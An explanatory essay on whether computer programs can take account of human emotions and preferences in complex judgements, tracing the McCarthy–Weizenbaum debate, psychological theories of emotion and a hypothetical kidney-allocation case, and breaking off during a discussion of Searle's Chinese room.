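# Whether algorithms can take account of human emotions and preferences in complex judgements

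## The claim and the terms it needs

Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have disagreed since the early decades of artificial intelligence (AI) about whether a computer can take account of human emotions and preferences in a complex judgement. A complex judgement weighs several unlike considerations with no agreed formula for combining them. A judge makes one when setting a sentence, as does a doctor when choosing which patient receives a transplant. Some computer scientists hold that a program could in principle do everything a human does in such a case, including the part played by emotion, and that better engineering will fix the failures of present programs. Critics reply that no program can compute some parts of such a judgement, that no program can learn them from what people say they prefer, or that people should keep making these judgements whatever machines can do.

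### McCarthy and Weizenbaum

Two computer scientists, John McCarthy of Stanford and Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, debated this question in 1976. McCarthy had helped to organise the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College from which AI took its name. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes the organisers' proposal to explore whether people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, the first chatbot, in the mid-1960s.

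Weizenbaum's program ELIZA scanned each typed sentence for keywords and applied a matching rule. If someone typed "I am" and then a phrase, it could reply "How long have you been" and repeat the phrase. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the style of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who left most of the talking to the patient. Berry (2023) explains in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. People still confided in the program. D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, retells the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months and who, after a few exchanges with it, asked him to leave the room. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues wrote in 1966 that a computer system for therapy could handle several hundred patients an hour.

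Weizenbaum found this appalling, and responded with his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's short account of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computation that a programmer can ultimately write down. Choosing rests on judgement, which can take in emotions and compare apples with oranges without first turning both into numbers. Weizenbaum would not use the word "judgement" for what a computer produces because, as he says in a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, the computer applies only logic, and the logic can have only one outcome.

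Weizenbaum argued that a computer's knowledge would come from an experience of the world that must differ from that of a human being who grows up among others, so its intelligence must always be "alien" to ours over a certain range of human affairs. D'Amato's summary of the book gives two examples: a computer has no hand with which to touch things, and it cannot share the fear of death that a defendant feels in a capital trial. McCarthy, in his draft review of the book, took Weizenbaum to mean that machines can never be very intelligent. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed to a page on which he had said that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain.

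Weizenbaum then turned to what people ought to do. He wrote that computers can make judicial decisions, and that some may even be correct, but that they will always rest on grounds no human being should accept. Showing that computers reach correct verdicts more often therefore wouldn't answer his objection.

Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, boiled the book down to an informal argument in three steps:

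1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience no language can describe.
3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the opening premise was harder to apply than it looks. For example, an election treats voters as anonymous units, and people want it to. He also noted that a gap in understanding is not enough to prove the conclusion, since a computer with limited abilities might still be moral and useful in some human affairs. Whether it would be depends on what dehumanises a person, which the book largely leaves readers to decide.

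McCarthy (1976) disputed the premise about understanding in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, written two days after Weizenbaum's response. His counter-example was that people who are deaf, dumb and blind have very different experience from others and yet develop surprisingly similar views of the world. The example gives some reason to doubt that different experience rules out understanding, though such people still have human bodies and human company, which a computer lacks. McCarthy also objected to blaming "rationality" when a program gives wrong answers because somebody put wrong assumptions into it. He wrote that the assumptions are at fault. This is an early form of the view that failures of machine judgement are engineering problems, since a programmer can replace a wrong assumption.

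The two men disagreed about what would count as success in therapy. McCarthy argued in his review that computer therapy would be moral if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders but harms the patient, and that a patient who talks to a machine for treatment may come to see himself as a mere object. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure anyone, because it destroys essential parts of the personality. He added that work on a computer therapist was premature until scientists understood mental processes better. D'Amato, a law professor, thought Weizenbaum had overlooked the cost of therapy, since most people could not afford a human therapist and had to choose between a computer and no therapist at all.

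Ten years later, McCarthy (1986) made his most sweeping statement in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, where he placed no limit on our eventual ability to understand humans well enough to put that understanding into a program. He added that a program might even learn by experiment how humans work and come to know more about them than they know about themselves, just as humans know more about dogs and viruses than dogs and viruses do. He called this view "just an opinion" and wrote that the problem was not ripe for attack. He considered the arguments on either side about as cogent as arguments over whether humanity will one day reach other galaxies.

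### Three claims in one

The optimistic view today usually combines three claims:

- A computer could in principle reproduce human judgement, emotion included.
- Where present systems fail at this, the failure is an engineering problem, which more data, a better model or better training would repair.
- Training a model on people's preferences is one way to carry out the repair.

Somebody can accept the claim about principle and reject the other two. McCarthy came close to this position in 1986. He expected AI to succeed eventually but did not think the problem was ripe for attack, though he allowed that somebody else, such as his fellow AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, might have ideas. If he was right, the problem needed scientific discovery before engineers could make much progress on it. Success with preference training in one task also does not show that the same training would fix every failure.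 No matter how many human choices a developer collects, they might not show why people made them.

The engineering claim currently has the most direct opponents. Paar (2026), a researcher in public law at the University of Graz, finds insurmountable structural incompatibilities between AI and judicial decision-making, and concludes that developers who keep adjusting AI in the hope that it will become "good enough" will fail. In Paar's view, a society that wanted AI judges would have to rethink the role of its judiciary in a democracy, and with it the nature of law. Weizenbaum's moral objection resembles Paar's in that a more accurate program would not answer either one. Both need a different kind of answer from the complaint that a model misreads pity or gives waiting time too little weight, which better training could conceivably fix.

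### One kidney, two patients

To illustrate these differences, suppose one kidney is available and two patients need it. An assessor must recommend who should get it, with the following facts on file.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life the transplant would add | 12 | 8 |
| Years already waited | 1 | 4 |
| Children | None | Two young children |

The assessor feels pity for B's children. Patient A would gain four more years of life than B, but B has waited three years longer. The judgement is complex because there is no agreed rule for converting a year of waiting into a year of life, or either into the needs of a child.

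An emotion is a reaction that evaluates a situation and changes a person's attention, feelings and readiness to act. The assessor's pity fits this definition, because it involves judging the children's position to be bad, paying more attention to that line of the file and being more inclined to help. Whether the pity should affect the recommendation is a separate question.

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, shown in a choice or stated in an answer. An assessor who recommends B has shown a preference for B. The same assessor might say in a survey that the patient who would gain the most years should always come first, and that stated preference would favour A.

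Utility is a number given to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. If an assessor prefers B to A, the utilities could be 2 for B and 1 for A, or 70 for B and 40 for A. The ranking alone does not determine which pair to use.

The programs in question today are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a very large number of internal values. It learns to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, and its developers then train it to answer people. A hospital could give such a model the two files and ask for a recommendation. Preference tuning is further training that makes a model more likely to produce the outputs people choose. In the kidney case, developers might collect many assessors' choices between many pairs of patients and tune the model towards those choices.

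### What the program is supposed to achieve

People who say that a computer could "do" the assessor's job may mean that it could predict the assessor's verdict, reproduce the way the assessor reached it, or give the verdict the assessor would endorse on reflection.

D'Amato's 1977 article describes a machine that would predict the outcomes of court cases. Lawyers would read a jurisdiction's reported cases and enter the relevant facts of each one, along with the side that won. The computer would then run a multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each fact is associated with each outcome. Given the facts of a new case, it would return a number such as 0.476 or -0.77. A positive number would mean that the plaintiff wins, and a negative one that the defendant wins. A number near zero would mark a close case, which a higher court might review.

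D'Amato applied the idea to a rule that seems to call for judgement. When an accident happens in one American state and the lawsuit is in another, a court must decide which state's law applies. Under an influential restatement of the law, the court evaluates each connection with a state by its "relative importance". If two earlier cases were alike except that one injury happened in an aeroplane and the other in a car, and the courts applied different laws, the regression would show that the result depends on the vehicle. D'Amato said that such a computer specifies exactly which facts matter instead of judging relative importance, and he thought this more precise than the restatement's formula.

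That may be good enough for prediction. But a judge might treat the aeroplane differently because it crossed the state in a few minutes, and a car that cuts across a corner of the state also spends only a few minutes there. A program that had learned to distinguish cases only by the type of vehicle would then give a different answer from the judge's in the car's case. D'Amato proposed entering more facts, including the time the parties spent in the state, which would help wherever earlier opinions mention them. He also recognised that the computer might find correlations nobody would accept as reasons, such as that parties with a certain number of letters in their names tend to win. The lawyers would therefore have to read each opinion in full and leave out facts that played no part in the court's reasoning.

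For some critics, the difference between predicting a verdict and reaching it for a judge's reasons is decisive. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, grants for the sake of argument that an AI system could accurately predict how a good judge would decide, but argues that the prediction would still come from correlations between features such as syntactic patterns in legal texts, whereas a valid judicial decision has to rest on a different kind of reason. How widely this argument applies depends on whether a given system uses only such correlations, which is partly a factual question.

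In the kidney case, a simple change to the file can show whether a program reproduces how the assessor reaches a verdict or only predicts the verdict. Suppose the assessor recommends B out of pity for B's children. A program trained on the assessor's past choices also recommends B, because the patient who had waited longer usually won in those choices. If the children are removed from B's file, the assessor switches to A, who would gain more years, but the program still recommends B. A program that reproduced the assessor's process would switch too. McCarthy and Weizenbaum would probably have disagreed about whether that program would also have to feel pity, or only to give the children the same weight as someone who felt it.

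A faithful copy of the assessor's judgement could still give a different verdict from the one the assessor would endorse on reflection. The next morning, the assessor might decide that a patient should not lose a kidney for having no children, and wish they had recommended A. Or the assessor might stand by B, having concluded that the children's need was a good reason and that pity had only drawn attention to it. The record of the original choice is the same in both cases, so a program that learns from the record alone cannot distinguish them. D'Amato raised a similar difficulty about judges. He imagined a judge with an unconscious bias towards deferential litigants. A program that predicted this judge's rulings perfectly would favour deferential litigants too, and the judge, on learning of the bias, might well want to reverse those rulings.

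## What emotion does in a human judgement

The assessor who still favours patient B the next morning thinks that pity served only to draw attention to the children's need. Psychologists have proposed several functions for emotion. It may interrupt what a person is doing, mark an option as good or bad, serve as evidence about the matter, or reflect the person's view of who caused a misfortune and whether they could have prevented it. A program without emotion would need a different substitute for each function.

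### Interrupting one goal for another

The psychologist Ulric Neisser complained in 1963 that human thinking begins in close association with emotion and serves many motives at once, while computer programs had neither feature. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, accepted this as a fair description of existing programs and set out to show how a system that can do only a few things at a time could have both features.

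Such a system works through a hierarchy of goals. Someone walking to a distant address aims to cover one block, then to cross the road, then to cover the next block. The walker can usually postpone a new goal, such as eating when mildly hungry, but must respond to a speeding car at once. Simon therefore added a second process that runs alongside the first, monitors for urgent conditions and interrupts the current goal when it detects one. He identified emotion with this interruption.

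Three kinds of input can trigger it: sudden events in the surroundings, bodily needs such as thirst, and memories that arouse anxiety. The output is a new goal and a matching course of action. The body often becomes aroused as well, and Simon assumed that this arousal produces the feeling of an emotion. He largely set arousal and feeling aside, and he doubted that his theory covered cases such as intense emotion in response to music.

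In the kidney case, a nurse might ring to say that patient A has suddenly got worse. Alarm would then make the assessor stop comparing the two files and find out whether A can still have surgery. The line about B's children could also interrupt the assessor by reminding them of another family. Either way, the emotion changes what the assessor works on next. Simon's theory doesn't determine how much the children should count once the assessor is thinking about them.

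Simon also expected emotion to fade with practice. Unskilled cyclists keep breaking off a conversation to look at the road, but with practice they can talk and balance at the same time. An assessor who has read a thousand files may feel little about B's children and still take them into account, because checking for dependants has become routine. An expert's calm is therefore poor evidence that emotion never contributed to how they judge.

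Programmers can build this function fairly easily. Simon pointed out that EPAM, an early program that simulated rote learning, already broke off its work whenever a new syllable appeared.

### Marking options as good or bad

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were impaired and they made poor decisions in their own lives. Damasio proposed that they lacked what he called somatic (bodily) markers.

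A somatic marker is a feeling that a person has learned to connect with the predicted outcome of an option. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) quotes Damasio's description of a negative marker as an alarm bell and a positive one as "a beacon of incentive". Its input is the option being considered and what the person has learned from similar choices. Its output is a push away from the option or a pull towards it, which can come before any reasoning about pros and cons. The person need not be aware of the marker, and the brain may simulate the associated bodily state without producing it.

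Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game, the Iowa gambling task. Players get $2,000 in play money and choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. Players don't know the penalties or the length of the game in advance.

| Decks | Win on each card | Penalties per 10 cards | Net result per 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | $250 loss |
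| C and D | $50 | $250 | $250 gain |

Within each pair, one deck has frequent small penalties and the other has rare large ones. A player does best by avoiding decks A and B, despite their bigger wins.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, had healthy people and patients with prefrontal damage play the card game. They measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they knew about it. Healthy players began to sweat more before risky choices, and to prefer the good decks, before they could explain which decks were good. The patients never developed this anticipatory response. Some patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does, and that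 knowledge without such biases may not be enough for good choices.

In that experiment, the researchers asked players to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. These questions were so open that a player with a tentative idea might not mention it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a more detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, estimated its average result, chance of a loss and size of losses, and named the deck they would choose if they could have only one.

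Maia and McClelland reproduced the earlier study's statistically significant results on behaviour when they used its original questions. When asked the detailed questions, most players showed that they could identify a good deck at the first interruption, after 20 cards, and from then on. They reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Players who chose well could nearly always give figures that justified the choice. Maia and McClelland argued that the good choices could be explained without assuming an unconscious marker, but they did not conclude that conscious knowledge had caused them.

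They also explained the rest of the evidence in other ways. In the original game the bad decks have the most variable results, so players might sweat at the uncertainty. When another team made the good decks more variable, players sweated more before choosing those. The patients might have had trouble abandoning a habit that had worked well, because one bad deck pays out $100 nine times before its first penalty, a loss of $1,250. Patients with this kind of damage find such reversals hard even in simple tasks. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked best at the start, the patients did about as well as healthy players.

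Bechara and colleagues replied that the hypothesis concerns a missing emotional signal, whether or not the player knows the facts. They would expect a patient to keep choosing the bad decks even after learning which ones they are. They also argued that a person needs an emotional "stop" signal to give up a habit, so trouble with reversals would be a sign of missing markers. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because almost any failure to change course would count in its favour unless researchers can detect the signal separately.

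Attempts to detect it in healthy people have had modest results. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) combined 15 studies in *Sweating the small stuff* and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory skin conductance and success at the game, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between players. Across eight studies, the difference in skin conductance between good and bad decks was smaller still (r = 0.10), and the reviewers thought unfavourable results had probably gone unpublished.

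*Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) used a simpler game with two "money machines", one of which changed without warning from the better choice to the worse one. Players learned which machine was better and adapted, though imperfectly, after the change. Anticipatory skin conductance did not reliably predict good choices in either of the two experiments, which had 36 players each. Samples of that size could miss a small effect, and Wright and Rakow called for much larger ones.

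The patients are still the best evidence that people can know the better option and fail to choose it. The evidence that bodily signals steer healthy people before they know which option is better is much weaker. The idea is also hard to apply to the kidney case, because a card player sees the result of every choice within seconds, whereas an assessor who recommends B never finds out how A would have lived with that kidney. Any markers the assessor has learned will therefore come only from the transplants they recommended.

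### Feelings as evidence about the matter

Someone viewing a flat to rent may feel uneasy and treat that feeling as a reason to say no. Psychologists call this "affect as information", where "affect" means both moods and emotions. The inputs are what the person feels at the time and what they believe caused the feeling, and the output is their opinion of the thing they are judging.

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore developed the theory from a puzzle about earlier experiments, in which people had liked others more when something unrelated put them in a good mood. Schwarz (2010) recalls that Clore wondered why, then, we don't all fall in love with the person who pays our wages.

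Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, asked 61 students to describe a recent happy or sad event vividly and then judge how satisfied they were with their lives. They also gave some students a different explanation for how they felt. Schwarz and Clore (2003) later explained that this tested two competing theories. If a sad mood lowers people's ratings by bringing sad memories to mind, it should do so whatever they think caused the mood. But if people treat the mood itself as evidence about their lives, its effect should disappear once they attribute it to something else.

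In a second experiment, they telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. According to Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Social Cognition and Affect*, the weather affected people's ratings of their lives only when nobody had called attention to the weather. Once an interviewer had mentioned it, the weather still affected their mood, but their mood no longer affected their ratings.

According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, later data overwhelmingly contradict the finding that the day's weather changes how satisfied people say they are. The bloggers add that the theory behind the experiment could still be right if, for example, ordinary weather hardly changes most people's moods.

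The theory depends on the distinction between integral and incidental emotions, which matters for any system that learns from human judgements. An integral emotion comes from considering the case itself, like the assessor's pity on reading about B's children. An incidental emotion comes from something else, such as a quarrel at breakfast, and the person carries it into the case. *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* (2024) reported that incidental disgust interferes with choices even in the Iowa gambling task.

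A hospital that wants a program to take account of its assessors' pity still has good reason to exclude the effects of unrelated moods, such as irritation after a quarrel at breakfast. More data can sometimes do this. If bad moods occur at random, a program trained on thousands of verdicts will largely average out their effects. But if one clinic's files always arrive late on Friday, when the assessors are tired and irritable, that clinic's patients will get harsher verdicts, and the program may learn to mark them down. More data collected in this way would only strengthen the pattern. The hospital would instead have to record when each assessor made each decision, or shuffle the files.

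### How pity turns to blame

People learn little more from a mood than whether things are good or bad. Appraisal theories are meant to explain why people feel one emotion rather than another. An appraisal is a person's evaluation of whether an event helps or harms somebody's goals, who or what caused it, and whether anyone could have controlled it. It is based on the event as the person understands it, and it produces a specific emotion and the readiness to act that comes with that emotion.

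The best-known version for programmers is the model in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins. It sorts emotions by whether a person is reacting to the consequences of an event, to somebody's action or to a thing. Pity, in this model, is displeasure at an event that is bad for someone else, and it weakens if that person seems to have deserved the event. Reproach, which is close to blame, is disapproval of someone else's action. Ortony, Clore and Collins wanted computers to reason about emotions in this way, and were not trying to build computers that had them.

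Take a man of 50 who will die within months unless he receives a new liver. An assessor could appraise his case in four steps:

1. **Consequence.** Is the event bad for him? Liver failure is about as bad as an event can be, so the assessor feels pity.
2. **Cause.** Did somebody's action bring it about? If he has an inherited disease, nobody's did, and the pity stands. If he drank heavily for years, his own did.
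3. **Control.** Could he have foreseen the harm and acted differently? The more the assessor thinks he could, the more responsible he seems.
4. **Emotion.** The assessor's pity falls and blame rises with the man's responsibility. Pity inclines the assessor to help him, and blame to put somebody else first.

A deliberately simple rule illustrates the change with numbers. The pity score is 10 × (1 − *r*) and the blame score is 10 × *r*, where *r* is the man's responsibility, from 0 for none to 1 for complete.

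| Cause of the liver failure | *r* | Pity | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited disease | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Drinking that began at 14, in a home where both parents drank | 0.3 | 7 | 3 |
| Drinking that began in adulthood and continued despite warnings | 0.8 | 2 | 8 |

The man is equally ill in all three rows. Pity and blame need not trade off as they do here, and an assessor might feel both strongly. The example also assumes that a transplant would add the same number of years in each case, but an assessor might worry that a drinker would start drinking again and damage the new liver. A program that ranked drinkers lower could be reflecting either that medical worry or the blame, and someone checking it would have to compare patients with the same expected survival to find out which.

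A computer can easily do the arithmetic and look up the diagnosis. The third step is harder. If a program gives 0.8 to the man who began at 14 because it missed that line in the file, an engineer can correct it. But two assessors who agree on every fact about his life may still disagree about whether *r* should be 0.3 or 0.6, because they disagree about how far someone's childhood excuses what they do as an adult, and more medical records would not settle that.

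Blame is an integral emotion here because it comes from the man's own history. But a hospital might still forbid its assessors to consider it, on the grounds that doctors should treat the sick regardless of who is at fault. So excluding incidental moods doesn't settle which integral emotions should affect the verdict.

### A program whose priorities change

Some computational models carry out appraisals much like the one above. A 2024 model by Jiayi Eurus Zhang and two colleagues checks how sudden an event is, whether it matters to a goal, whether it helps that goal and how much power the agent has over it, then predicts how strongly someone would feel an emotion. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* that the predicted emotion has no effect on what the model then does.

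Their own model, published in August 2026, is closer to Simon's idea. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring reward. An agent moves around a grid of nine squares containing a fruit tree and a box of batteries. Each action uses one point of energy, a battery restores energy to full, and fruit counts as achievement. The game ends if the agent runs out of energy or asks for help.

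Liu and colleagues trained the agent in two stages. First, they trained a controller to act under any given balance between achievement and energy. They then froze the controller and trained a second network to choose the balance at each moment. They rewarded this network only for keeping the agent alive, and gave it no rule such as "look for batteries when energy is low". They call the changing balance an "emotional preference".

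For example, the controller might score a move towards the fruit at 8 for achievement and 1 for energy, and a move towards the battery at 1 and 6. With weights of 0.9 on achievement and 0.1 on energy, the fruit gets 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3 and the battery gets 1.5, so the agent heads for the fruit. If the second network reverses the weights, the fruit gets 1.7 and the battery 5.5, so the agent turns towards the battery. The change in priorities alters the agent's behaviour without changing its skills.

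The trained network usually prioritised energy. In 93% of the moments when it strongly favoured achievement, no batteries were left to collect. The agent survived for an average of 14.97 steps, against 12.88 with the best fixed balance and 14.53 with the better of two hand-written rules. An agent trained directly to survive collected almost no fruit but survived longer, for 16.00 steps. Liu and colleagues proved that this kind of shortfall comes from the limits of the frozen controller, and would vanish if the controller could produce the best action in every situation.

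The narrow lead over a one-line rule about batteries suggests the task was too simple to need much flexibility. The researchers also tried a larger game with safety as a third goal. Priorities again changed with the situation, but the agent trained only for survival still lasted longer.

Liu and colleagues say they have modelled only one function of emotion. They leave out appraisal, bodily responses, readiness to act, social understanding and subjective experience. The second network also has no memory, so the agent cannot stay frightened after a danger passes or grow resentful over time. They suggest adding an internal state that carries over from one step to the next, which is an ordinary engineering task.

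The network could learn when to favour batteries because the researchers had chosen survival as the overall goal, and every game showed how well the agent had met it. A program for transplant assessment would also need an overall goal by which to score each recommendation, but the assessors have not agreed on one. Without it, the program could not learn in the same way how far pity for B's children should shift the balance between years gained and years waited.

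## Whether a computer could reproduce it in principle

Even if the assessors never agree on a goal, some program might still weigh pity exactly as one particular assessor does. The most general argument that such a program is possible starts from physics:

1. Physical processes in the assessor's brain and body, responding to their surroundings, produce the assessor's judgement, including any emotion in it.
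2. A computer could simulate those processes as accurately as necessary.
3. An accurate enough simulation would reach the same verdicts when given the same files.

If all three premises are true, some possible program would reach the assessor's verdicts by the same steps the assessor does. If the children were removed from patient B's file, the simulated assessor would switch to patient A, as the real one does. Someone could also run the simulation on to the next morning to see whether the simulated assessor still agreed with choosing B.

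Most scientists accept both premises. People who believe that an immaterial soul does some of the judging reject premise 1. The physicist Roger Penrose, the best-known opponent of premise 2, argues that human understanding depends on physical processes no computer can simulate.

Premise 3 needs care because people are inconsistent. Suppose the assessor saw the same two files on ten mornings, with no memory of the earlier ones, and recommended B on seven of them. A tiny difference in brain state might decide the verdict on any one morning, so nobody could expect a simulation to match it. A simulation that chose B about seven times in ten would agree with the assessor about as often as the assessor's verdicts on different mornings agree with each other.

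The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a fierce early critic of AI, accepted part of this argument. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he agreed that the body's movements presumably obey laws a computer could handle. If the nervous system works like a device made of salt solutions, a computer could in principle solve the equations for those solutions. But this would not show that the nervous system is a computer, just as a boat's equations of motion do not show that the boat is one. The computer would also be processing information about salts, whereas the assessor was processing information about patients. AI researchers wanted programs that directly matched and classified facts about the world, and Dreyfus saw nothing in physics to show that such a program could reproduce human behaviour.

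He also suspected that the laws of physics might rule out the full simulation. Hans Bremermann had calculated that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. At that rate a computer as heavy as the Earth would process about 4 × 10⁹¹ bits in a billion years, and some search problems grow so fast that they would require more than that.

Whether a simulated brain would come near Bremermann's limit depends on how much detail the simulation needs. By high estimates, a brain has about 10¹⁵ connections between nerve cells. Updating each one a thousand times a second would take 10¹⁸ updates a second, a tiny fraction of what the limit allows for a single gram of matter. An ordinary computer could not feasibly simulate every particle exactly, because under quantum physics each added particle multiplies the work. Nobody knows how much detail a verdict depends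 on, but it would be surprising if it depended on every particle.

### Emotions as ways of thinking

Marvin Minsky gave reasons to expect a much simpler program. People often say that a computer cannot do something because it has no feelings. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) suggested rewording this to say that a computer cannot do it because all it can do is execute "incredibly intricate processes, perhaps millions at a time", which sounds much less convincing. He also pointed out that "impossible" describes the task, whereas "hard to imagine" describes the person thinking about it.

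Minsky disliked theories that divide the mind into a reasoning half and an emotional half, because they encouraged people to assume that computers, whose circuits follow logic, could only reason. He compared this to trying to learn what houses are for by studying how bricks work. In 1964 his student T. G. Evans finished a program that found analogies between geometric figures, a task many people had thought too intuitive for a machine. Minsky concluded that the sceptics had mistaken their own inability to explain such thinking for a limit on computers.

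In a later book, *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he described emotional states as different ways of thinking, which the brain enters by switching some of its resources on and others off. In the kidney case, pity might increase attention to dependants, bring to mind ways of helping them and reduce attention to the comparison of years gained. A programmer could try to build those changes without simulating nerve cells. The small agent that shifted its priorities between fruit and batteries already does something similar.

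Minsky's rewording shows that an argument is weak, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks a feeling is more than a process. He admitted that our ideas about the human mind were as primitive as our ideas about the limits of computers.

Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked what a computer would need before we could say it had emotions. Her book *Affective Computing* (1997), which gave its name to a field of research, identifies five components of a healthy person's emotional system. The assessor might show all of them.

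| Component | Example in the assessor |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that appears emotional | Speaking more softly about B's children |
| Fast reactions that come before reasoning | Alarm when the telephone rings at night |
| Emotions that result from reasoning | Pity after working out what B's death would mean for the children |
| Emotional experience | Noticing the pity and the tight throat that comes with it, and feeling it |
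| Effects on other processes in mind and body | Remembering a similar family and becoming readier to help |

This makes the question "Can a computer have emotions?" easier to handle, because a system may have some components and lack others. A chatbot that writes sympathetic sentences has the first component. If its sympathy never affects its recommendations, it lacks the part of the last component that matters most for a verdict. Engineers can work on nearly everything in the table except subjective feeling, which nobody knows how to build into a machine or test for.

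### A body and its needs

A transplant file may contain hundreds of facts, but the assessor sees at once that the waiting time matters and the colour of the folder does not. According to Dreyfus, people can do this because their tasks, and ultimately the needs of their bodies and social lives, organise what they experience, so they notice what is relevant without first listing the facts. A digital computer, on his account, starts with separate, neutral facts and somehow has to work out which ones matter.

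A programmer might respond by giving the computer a utility function, which lists goals and their priorities. Dreyfus answered that a program consults this list at set points to score its options, while a person's concerns are active at every moment and affect what the person notices in the first place. For the same reason, he objected to Simon's theory that emotions interrupt thinking, since he thought they accompany and guide it throughout.

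Dreyfus also answered that people have no complete list of needs for a programmer to copy. A need often starts as a vague restlessness and becomes definite only when something satisfies it. A man who falls in love, for example, comes to need a particular woman he did not need before. Dreyfus concluded that a digital machine could not simulate such needs, because it only passes through a series of definite states.

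That conclusion is too quick. A program in a definite state can represent something vague, for example by assigning probabilities to several possible goals and revising them as it learns. Dreyfus's doubts were about digital computers, and he did not think that only humans could have needs. He saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were sufficiently like a human being's.

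Systems that learn from examples weaken Dreyfus's case further. Nobody writes rules to tell a language model which facts in a file are relevant, yet current models routinely pick out the waiting time and ignore the folder. Dreyfus based his 1972 verdict partly on the "current stagnation" of AI research, and that evidence is out of date. Twenty years later, in a new edition of the book, he narrowed the claim. He accepted that a network could learn without rules, but argued that it would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs, desires and emotions and had a body like ours.

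*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) continues this line of criticism. It accepts that deep learning avoids the problems of rule-based systems, but objects that language models calculate relevance without caring about it. Such a model turns each word into a list of numbers and compares two lists by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results, an operation called a dot product. In a simplified example, the model might use the list (3, 1) to find words relevant to "need". If "children" has the list (2, 1), its score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If "folder" has (0, 1), its score is 1, so "children" has more influence on how the model interprets "need".

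If a computer's lack of caring never changed its verdicts, the objection would concern only what goes on inside the machine. If it does change them, the errors should appear where human writing gives little guidance. Suppose a hospital introduces a treatment that is exhausting in a way no patient has yet described. A human assessor can imagine what it would do to their own body, while a model has to reason from descriptions of other treatments. Once patients have written about the treatment, their accounts could close much of the gap.

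Developers have also started to connect such models to robots with cameras and moving parts, which gives them a kind of body. *Transforming Agency* (2024) describes this work and argues that it brings AI much closer to the views of its traditional critics. This is truer of skills than of needs, since a robot can learn to pick up a cup without ever being thirsty.

### A different upbringing

Weizenbaum's argument that a computer's different upbringing leaves it alien to some human affairs does not count against any of the three premises, because a perfect simulation of an adult assessor would include everything the assessor's childhood had left in the brain. The argument does apply to programs built in other ways, which include every program now in use. Even so, Weizenbaum thought it wrong to declare something impossible for computers merely because nobody yet knows how to do it.

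A language model learns about childhood, illness and grief second-hand, from far more writing than any one person could read. McCarthy's example of people who can neither see nor hear suggests that someone can learn a great deal about the world from limited sensory input. But people seldom write down what they take for granted, and some of what an assessor knows from sitting with a dying parent may not be in any text.

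Human judges have the same problem to a smaller degree. A judge from a wealthy family may have to sentence a man who grew up in children's homes. Courts deal with this by letting the man and his witnesses describe his life, and a model can read the same testimony. The judge still has the advantage of having been a child and having been afraid. Researchers could test how much that advantage matters by comparing the verdicts of people and models in cases that depend on such experiences. If the models did worse, better testimony or training data might help. Weizenbaum would have expected some of the gap to remain however much the models read.

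### Whether a verdict needs the feeling

The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could behave exactly as if it understood and still understand nothing. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker would accept, although he knows no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since he would be running one without understanding the questions or his answers.

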